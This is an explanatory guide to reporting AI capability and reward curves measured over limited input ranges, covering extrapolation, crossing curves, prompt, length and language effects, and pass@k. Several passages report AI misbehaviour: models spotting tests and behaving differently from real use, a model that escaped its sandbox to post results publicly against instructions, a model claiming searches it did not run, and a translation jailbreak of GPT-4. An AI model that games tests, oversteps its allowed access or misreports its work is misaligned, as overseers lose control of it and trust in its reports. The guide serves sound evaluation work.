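# Reporting AI capability and reward curves over restricted input ranges without misleading

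## What a performance curve over a limited range can and cannot show

A capability curve is a graph of how well an AI system performs as one feature of its task or test changes. The vertical axis shows a score, such as the share of problems solved. The horizontal axis shows the input variable, such as document length, task difficulty, the number of attempts allowed or the computing budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents (AI programs that work through a task step by step with software tools) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These are two points on a capability curve whose input variable is task length.

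A reward curve has the same form, but it plots the score that developers train or select a system to maximise, usually against the amount of training. Researchers call this score a proxy reward because it only stands in for what people want. Training can keep raising the proxy after real quality has begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Each point on a capability curve is an average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the success curve of an AI system as p(t) = E[Y | T = t]. Here Y is 1 when the system completes a task and 0 when it fails, T is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and E is the average over tasks from some collection. The curve therefore depends on the collection of tasks as well as the system. The average can also hide differences between tasks of similar length. METR, a research non-profit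 that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The fixed conditions are everything the testers hold constant while measuring the curve. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list many of them under "operational context": how the testers reach the system, its settings, the tools it may use, its budget of queries or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the hardware. Prompt wording and language are also fixed conditions. None of these appears on either axis, but changing any of them can move the whole curve.

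### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a program that summarises documents. The program's score is the share of a document's key points that the summary contains. The company tests the program on 200 English texts of 1, 5, 10 and 20 pages. The company uses one prompt wording, pastes in each text as a single block, and finds scores of 95% to 97%. The tested range, meaning the values at which the company measured the program, runs from 1 to 20 pages.

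The customers are law firms with contracts of up to 100 pages, so the range of use, meaning the values the system will meet in deployment, is five times as long as the tested range. Neither the company nor its customers know that the program passes at most 50 pages to the language model inside it, dropping pages from the beginning of longer texts without warning. If the key points are spread evenly through the text, the score on a text of L pages, for L above 50, is 97% × 50/L. The table compares this with a rival product that splits long texts into parts and scores 92% at every length.

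| Pages | Tested? | Summariser | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | yes | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | yes | 97% | 92% |
| 20 | yes | 97% | 92% |
| 40 | no | 97% | 92% |
| 50 | no | 97% | 92% |
| 60 | no | 81% | 92% |
| 100 | no | 49% | 92% |

The company's plot shows only the four tested lengths. It supports the claim "On English texts of 1 to 20 pages, the summaries contained 95–97% of the key points." It also suggests, but does not support, the claim that the summariser would score about 97% on a 40-page text. That claim is true, but the same claim about a 100-page text is false, and a reader could not tell this from the plot.

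The example is close to real software. OpenAI's *Module* entry on truncation, from the documentation for one of its programming libraries, describes two settings for input that exceeds the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. By default, the request fails with an error. Under "auto", the system drops items from the beginning of the conversation and continues. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages, notes that a model given an over-long document reads the end of it, while users almost always expect the opposite.

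### Four ways a correct plot can mislead

The curve may turn outside the tested range. The summariser's score rises from 95% to 97% as texts grow from 1 to 20 pages, but its turning point, where a rising or level curve starts to fall, is at 50 pages. A reader who extends the trend from the tested range would expect the summariser to do at least as well on long contracts. Dropped text is only one possible cause of a fall. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, across five models and four tasks, longer inputs lowered performance even when the model could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. Such a decline could start gradually enough to look like noise in a test that stops at 20 pages.

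Two systems' curves may also cross. The summariser beats its rival at every tested length, yet the rival is ahead from 53 pages on, and at 80 pages it leads by 92% to 61%. A law firm that bought on the strength of the plot would have bought the wrong product. METR (2026) looked for such a crossing between AI agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The input variable was money spent. METR put the human rate of progress, very roughly, at $2,500 for each 1% improvement, ran agents on budgets of more than $10,000, and estimated that the curves crossed somewhere between $0 and $3,000. On those estimates the best agents would win a comparison that stopped at $1,000 and lose one that went on to $10,000. (METR also had to check that the curves were real. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but when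 METR re-tested their final programs the gain over the starting point was gone.)

Some behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold even when the average score changes gradually. The slope of the summariser's average score changes at 50 pages, but at the same point page 1 stops having any influence on the summary. A firm that cares about the definitions on the first page of a contract loses all of them at once. People can exploit such a threshold, and the range of use includes their inputs. A supplier who knew of the cut-off could put an unwelcome clause on page 1 and pad the contract to 60 pages.

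*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's F1 score fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 as inputs grew from 40% to 50% of its maximum context of 128,000 tokens. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missing answers. Tests that ended at 40% would not have shown this drop.

A threshold can go unnoticed between tested points as well as beyond them. If the company added a test at 100 pages and drew a straight line from 20 pages to 100, the line would show 79% at 50 pages, where the true score is still 97%. Readers would see a slow decline and have no reason to look for a threshold.

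The threshold may depend on a variable that nobody thought to plot. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that the "auto" setting cut some inputs to GPT-5.2 to about 72,000 tokens, although one of them gave the model's maximum input as 272,000. When one user sent about 136,000 tokens as a single block, it was cut to 72,002, but the same amount of text in two equal blocks went through whole. The truncation depended on the size of each block. A tester who used conversations made of many short messages could have plotted an accurate curve of performance against total length without encountering the problem.

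A test sample may also miss rare failures, even well inside the tested range. Suppose the summariser drops the word "not" from a clause in one text out of 5,000, reversing the clause's meaning. The chance that 200 test texts include no such error is 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 96%. Customers who together run 10,000 contracts a day would see about two of these errors daily. Testers would need far more texts, rather than more lengths, to detect this error reliably.

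A sample can show no problems by chance, but also because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish between test settings and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. For such a model, being tested is one of the fixed conditions, and it is hard to vary.

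### Interpolation and extrapolation

To interpolate is to estimate a value between tested points, and to extrapolate is to estimate one beyond them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts a prediction as interpolation if its input lies inside the convex hull of the data points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This definition also works for several variables at once. When length is the only variable for the summariser, the hull is the range from 1 to 20 pages. With a second variable, it is easier to step outside the hull without noticing. Suppose the company tests texts of 1 to 20 pages with no tables, and one-page texts with up to 30 tables. A 20-page text with 30 tables then lies outside the hull, although the company has tested both 20-page texts and texts with 30 tables.

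A close fit inside the range is weak evidence about the outside because a great many functions agree on the tested points and part company beyond them. Take any curve f(x) that passes through the summariser's four measured scores. The curve

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − 1)(x − 5)(x − 10)(x − 20)

passes through the same four scores whatever the value of c, since the added term is zero at 1, 5, 10 and 20 pages. Set c to −0.00001 percentage points. Between 1 and 20 pages the two curves never differ by as much as a twentieth of a point, a gap that no test of 200 texts could detect. At 50 pages g lies 26 points below f.

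Trained models can also perform alike over one range of inputs and differently outside it. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) compared two versions of a statistical model trained on data from the rule y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, plus a little noise, with every input between 0 and 1. On new inputs from that range, the two versions did about equally well. On inputs between 1.3 and 2.0, one did far worse because its predictions could not leave the range of outputs in its training data. Those outputs reached about 6, while the rule gives 12 when all three inputs are 2.0.

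Forecasts of AI progress face the same difficulty, with the date as the input variable. METR found that models' time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data more closely than the exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, though they caution that the two fits minimise different quantities. Their curve was steepest in June 2025, the point at which an S-curve of this type reaches half its final height. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of no more than about five hours. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative and said that data alone could not rule out either shape.

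Later evidence suggests there was no plateau that early. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to May 2026, still describe the growth in time horizons as exponential. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A later plateau is more difficult to test. Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model that stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so data from before that summer could not have distinguished the two.

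Extrapolation can be reliable when something other than the fit supports it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) identifies classes of functions for which the error shrinks at a known rate even when the test inputs lie far from the training data. The functions have to be holomorphic, which means they are so smooth that their values on one small region determine their values everywhere else. The summariser's curve is not holomorphic, because it is level from 10 to 50 pages and then falls. The company would have had to know about the cut-off already to tell whether the guarantee applied.

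Interpolation is safer because measurements on both sides constrain the estimate, but it too depends on an assumed shape. METR's standard method assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The straight-line fit does not capture this difference, even though there is plenty of data in that region.

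### Where the fault lies

Every test covers a limited range, because long tasks are expensive to build and run, the possible inputs are endless, and nobody knows in advance everything that users will try. Stopping at 20 pages is not in itself deceptive, but the wording of the report can lead readers to infer more than was tested. A law firm that reads "Accuracy stays above 95%" may assume that the figure applies to its own contracts. The caption "95–97% on texts of 1 to 20 pages; longer texts not tested" doesn't encourage that assumption, even though the plot could be the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives estimates well beyond its data, but it states openly that many of them are extrapolations past the task lengths in the benchmarks.

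Testing over a limited range can also understate performance. If the company had tested only 100-page contracts, each pasted in as one block, it would have reported 49%. A user who split each contract into two halves and summarised them separately would get about 97% from the same program. An overstated score is more harmful to a buyer, but an understated one is more harmful when judging whether a system could help with a cyberattack, because it makes the system look safer than it is. This is one reason evaluators leave a safety margin between the measured result and the level they judge dangerous.

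## Choosing which prompts, lengths and conversations to test

The makers of the invented summariser could have found its 50-page cut-off before any law firm did. They needed to compare their test with their customers' work, one input variable at a time:

1. List the input variables that could affect performance in use.
2. Estimate the range of use for each, including inputs from people who want the system to fail.
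3. Mark the values that the test covered.
4. Extend the test along each variable until the score reaches its floor or ceiling, or until the range of use ends.

A small coverage table can hold the results. Here is one for the summariser, with invented figures for the customers' habits.

| Input variable | Range of use | Tested range | Share of use outside the tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | 1 to 100 pages | 1, 5, 10 and 20 pages | 40% |
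| How the text arrives | one block or several parts | one block | 15% |
| Place in the conversation | 1st to 30th message | 1st message | 50% |
| Language | English and Spanish | English | 10% |
| Prompt wording | whatever customers type | one wording | nearly all |
| Resemblance to a test | real contracts, with names and typing errors | clean texts written for the test | nearly all |

A request is within the tested range only if it is within range on every row. If we ignore the two rows marked "nearly all" and assume the other four are independent, about 23% of real requests (60% × 85% × 50% × 90%) resemble the test in length, form, place and language.

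The company cannot test every combination, since five values for each of six variables make 15,625. It can change one variable at a time from a typical request, then add common combinations and a few extreme ones, such as a 100-page Spanish contract sent late in a conversation.

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to which variables belong in the table. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A prompt's layout, which makes no difference to a human reader, can also have a large effect on a model.

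### Estimating the range of use

Past inputs are usually the best evidence about future ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a newer model would misbehave in real use. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, had the newer model write the next reply, and measured how often the replies were bad. Where the frequency of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before got it right in 7 of 13.

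The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to the choice of conversations. A representative sample of inputs doesn't help much if the conditions held fixed during testing don't match those in real use.

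Logs also have gaps. The sample left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and every conversation with an attached file. For a document summariser, conversations with attachments would make up most of the range of use. Outside testers have no access to such logs, but they can use public collections. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

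Past traffic is a worse guide to deliberate misuse than to ordinary use. For example, a supplier who pads a contract to hide a clause will choose whatever length works, even if that length has been rare. The range of use for such people therefore includes every input the system accepts.

### How far to extend the test

The summariser's makers would add tests at 40, 60, 80 and 100 pages, and the scores would place the turning point between 40 and 60. They could stop at 100 pages, where the range of use ends, even though the score is still falling. Tests at 50 pages (97%) and 55 pages (88%) would narrow down the turning point, and an engineer would probably then look for a page limit in the code.

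If no natural end exists, the test should continue until the curve reaches its ceiling or its floor, which is the score that guessing would earn. Reaching the floor also checks the measurement. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave this advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing image classifiers against attackers who alter the pictures. Testers plot accuracy against the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so accuracy must fall to the level of guessing. If the curve levels off above that, the attack is faulty, and the plot probably overstates the classifier's robustness to small changes too, even though those results look plausible.

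The same check works for language models. If a model's score on a reading test stays at 90% after testers remove the passage, the questions don't measure reading.

### Prompt wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the colons, spacing, capital letters and line breaks in prompts and kept the content the same. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, varied by 76 percentage points between formats on one task. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking.

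Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Many earlier studies had scored answers by rigid matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the answers by meaning instead, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking was more stable.

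Stable averages can hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times per prompt. Asking politely rather than commanding changed the success rate on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, in both directions, and the changes roughly cancelled out over the whole set. A buyer who cares about the average could therefore ignore the wording, but it matters to someone who needs one particular kind of question answered.

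Ten wordings taken from customers' requests would be a reasonable start for the summariser. The company should report the lowest and highest scores as well as the mean, because each customer uses only one wording.

### Input length

As the previous section described, longer inputs lower performance even with nothing to distract the model. How soon the fall appears depends on the kind of question. In many length tests, researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask about it in nearly the same words, so a model can find it by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *NoLiMa*. A text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. All 13 models tested were advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of their short-text scores.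 GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

A company could test a model on documents of every length up to 100 pages and still report a misleadingly flat curve if its questions only required finding a matching phrase. Lawyers ask whether one clause contradicts another, so the test should include such questions at every length.

### Conversation length

A long conversation differs from a long document because the user supplies information bit by bit and the model replies before it has everything. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on performance in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They cut complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and revealed one piece per message. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. As a control, they put all the pieces into a single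 message, and the models did almost as well as with the original instruction. This suggests that most of the loss came from spreading the instruction over several messages rather than from rewording it. In a typical failure, the model guessed at a full answer after the first message or two and then did not abandon it.

Safety behaviour can also weaken in long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that violated those safeguards. A test that used only single messages would miss the later failure.

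That October, OpenAI reported results from a new set of difficult long conversations, chosen because failure was likely. It estimated that its latest model had stayed more than 95% reliable. This was an improvement, but a single figure for all the long conversations doesn't show whether reliability was still falling at the longest ones. To find out, testers need scores at several lengths, such as after 5, 20, 80 and 300 messages.

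For AI agents, the corresponding variable is how long they work without a person stepping in. This differs from the task length in METR's tests, which is the time a human would need. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, the model had been told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, found one, and posted the results on a public website. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have recorded no breach. Earlier models gave up at the same obstacle, so the shorter test would have been long enough for them.

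OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training the new model to remember instructions kept it following them for longer. The company now recommends that tests match real use in run length as well as content. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists longer interactions among the areas where the company is still extending its tests.

### Language

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English. When the researchers tried several of the other languages for each request, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of them for 79% of the requests. English-only tests had measured the safeguard accurately for English, but attackers could use other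 languages.

Ability also varies by language. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), by Xuan, Yang and colleagues, contains the same 11,829 exam questions in each of 29 languages. Among the 36 models they tested, scores were up to 24.3% higher in languages with plenty of training data than in languages with little.

Language can also change the effect of other variables, such as text length. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested models on long texts in 26 languages and found that the performance gap between high- and low-resource languages widened as texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For long Spanish contracts, adding the loss from length to the loss from language could therefore underestimate the total loss.

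### Inputs that look like a test

Test results can mislead if the model can tell test prompts from real ones and behaves differently on them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) shows how much this matters. Suppose a company thinks its coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant would try to write secure code, while a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If 1,000 test tasks turn up no insecure code, the odds that the assistant is misaligned drop from 1:1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰:1, or less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise the tests and behaved well in all of them, it would pass as surely as an aligned one, and the odds would remain 1:1. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in this way, using software that detected the test and switched to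 a cleaner mode.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models for the British government. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. In a set of 500 cases, 480 would show how the model acts when it suspects a test, which may rarely happen in ordinary use, and only 20 would show how it acts when the possibility doesn't come up. The percentage alone is not enough to tell whether the model believed it was being tested or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

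Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it encounters while working. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

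The likely reason is that many of the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Infobae gives a success rate of 61.3% when the model's reasoning identified the right purpose, and 22.8% when the model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to separate cause from correlation. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the exact size of the gap between them is uncertain. But OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use.

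A small experiment on an Anthropic model is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's supposed purpose matters most, although it seems at first to disagree. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported the effect of adding one line to the start of a prompt that tempted models to cheat. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the models that they were being tested, but it also revealed that the test was about behaviour, so the supposed purpose could explain the drop. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative.

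Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it could recognise one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Yet the model had never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on the tests of coding, mathematics and research skill. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py, made the tests recognisable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

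Testers can treat a model's belief that it is being tested like any other row of the coverage table and vary it. Replaying real conversations makes a test look more like real use. In the simulated deployment of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the records as tests, close to the rate for real use. Testers can also add and remove a notice that names the test's purpose, to see how much the result depends on what the model believes. Neither method works permanently, because a setting that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. If doubt remains, testers can state it in the report. UK AISI, for example, found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved differently because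 they knew they were being tested.

### Errors that a wider range can add

Accuracy can fall when a test is extended to larger problems, for reasons that have little to do with the system's ability. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded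 that the models' reasoning ability breaks down beyond a certain problem size.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen objected that the models had to print every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds Apple's limit of 64,000. Lawsen also objected to the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the test counted every such case as a failure. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, instead of the moves themselves, they did well on 15 disks.

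The scoring also makes the curve fall as disks are added, because one wrong move fails the whole answer. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 8 disks (255 moves) in 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 13 disks in 0.03%. The curve would look like a collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

These objections explain only part of the result. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten disks, where the moves take up about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen later acknowledged that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the tests with corrections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the River Crossing set included only solvable puzzles, the collapse disappeared and models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with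 the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through the solution in stages.

Changing the system around the model then removed that limit as well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues handled each move in separate language model calls and chose the move by a vote among several answers. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. So the Apple curve was roughly right for the Tower of Hanoi under its fixed conditions (one model, one long answer, no tools), but wrong for River Crossing under any conditions.

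Anyone who extends a range can guard against such errors. An ordinary program can confirm that each new item has a solution. The output limit should leave room for both the longest correct answer and the reasoning before it. Reporting a score for each step alongside the score for the whole task distinguishes a loss of skill from a build-up of small errors. The next section covers how scores depend on the token budget.

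### How the mix of inputs changes the average

A test can cover the whole range of use and still give a misleading average if it contains the wrong proportions. Suppose the summariser's makers remove the page limit and test the new version on 200 contracts, ten of them longer than 20 pages. This time they count a summary as correct if it has no serious error. Accuracy is 98% on the short contracts and 60% on the long ones. As long contracts make up 5% of the test, the overall accuracy is

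0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

According to the coverage table, however, 40% of the contracts in real use are longer than 20 pages. For the customers, the figure is

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

Both lines describe the same program, with the same score on each kind of contract. The 13.3-point difference is the error in the share of long contracts (0.35) times the gap between the two scores (38 points). If the program did equally well on both kinds, the mix would not affect the overall score.

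The company can correct the average without running another test, by weighting each group's score by its share of real use. But this puts 40% of the weight on just ten long contracts, of which the program got six right. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on long contracts therefore runs from about 31% to 83%, and the corrected average could lie between 71% and 92%. If the program got 60 of 100 long contracts right, the interval for the average would narrow to between 79% and 86%. The company should also report the 60% accuracy on long contracts, because neither average is useful to a firm that handles only those.

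## Reporting how scores change with attempts and computing budget

Whoever runs a test decides how many attempts the system gets at each problem and how many tokens it may use. These choices can change a score as much as the test questions do. If a report gives "70% on competition mathematics" without them, readers see one point on a curve and can't tell how the score changes with attempts or budget. The same system might score 40% on a tenth of the token budget, or 90% with ten attempts.

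### Counting success over several attempts

The most common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so testers make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate

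1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

for any k up to n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct attempt. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting 3/10 into the first formula instead would give 83.2%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repeated tests.

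Two other measures also use k attempts. Majority voting, often written cons@k for "consensus", grades only the most frequent of the k answers. The other measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, pass@64 is practically 100% and the chance of 64 right answers is practically zero. The result of majority voting depends on how often the wrong answers agree. If they are all different, the right answer almost always wins, but if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer, the right one wins only about 3% of the time.

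The choice between these measures should follow from what happens to the answers in use. pass@k suits tasks where a cheap check can pick out the correct attempt, such as code with a thorough set of tests. Without a check, users have to vote or guess. As METR (2026) notes in a review of capability metrics, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude, while voting levelled off after several hundred. Success on every attempt suits an agent that repeats a job unsupervised. (People who want harmful answers can retry too, which the section on rare failures covers.)

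### When curves cross

Suppose model A solves each of 70% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. Model B solves each problem with probability 0.2 per attempt. A's pass@k is 0.7 × (1 − 0.1ᵏ) and B's is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Attempts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 89.3% |

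B overtakes A between five and six attempts. A plot that stopped at four would show A ahead at every point, and the only sign of the crossing would be that B's curve is still climbing while A's is flat. But A is far better for a job that must succeed every time. On average, it succeeds on all six attempts for 37% of problems, compared with 0.006% for B.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a way to check whether A could regain the lead at some larger k. The method compares, for each probability p, the share of problems on which each model's success rate is at most p. A's share is 30% for every p below 0.9, while B's is zero below 0.2 and 100% from 0.2 upward. The curves can cross at most as many times as the difference between these shares changes sign. Here it changes sign once, so B stays ahead. Real models have more varied success rates, and Liu constructed pairs of curves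 that cross as many as six times.

Equal numbers of attempts may also cost different amounts. If one attempt by A costs as much as ten by B, then for the same money B scores 89% with ten attempts and A scores 63% with one. In that case, the horizontal axis should show money spent.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Crossings of this kind are central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems with checkable answers and reinforces correct attempts. RLVR usually raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also lets models solve problems that the base model, the version before this training, could not solve.

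They compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 (with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics tests, with k up to 128 on most tests and 1,024 on the smallest. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at values of k in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

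Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. This table shows its scores on held-out problems similar to the training set and on the easier MATH500 test.

| Training steps | pass@1, similar problems | pass@256, similar problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

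They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the set of solutions it can reach. The results in the MATH500 column are less clear-cut, because after 150 steps the trained model was still ahead of its base at 256 attempts.

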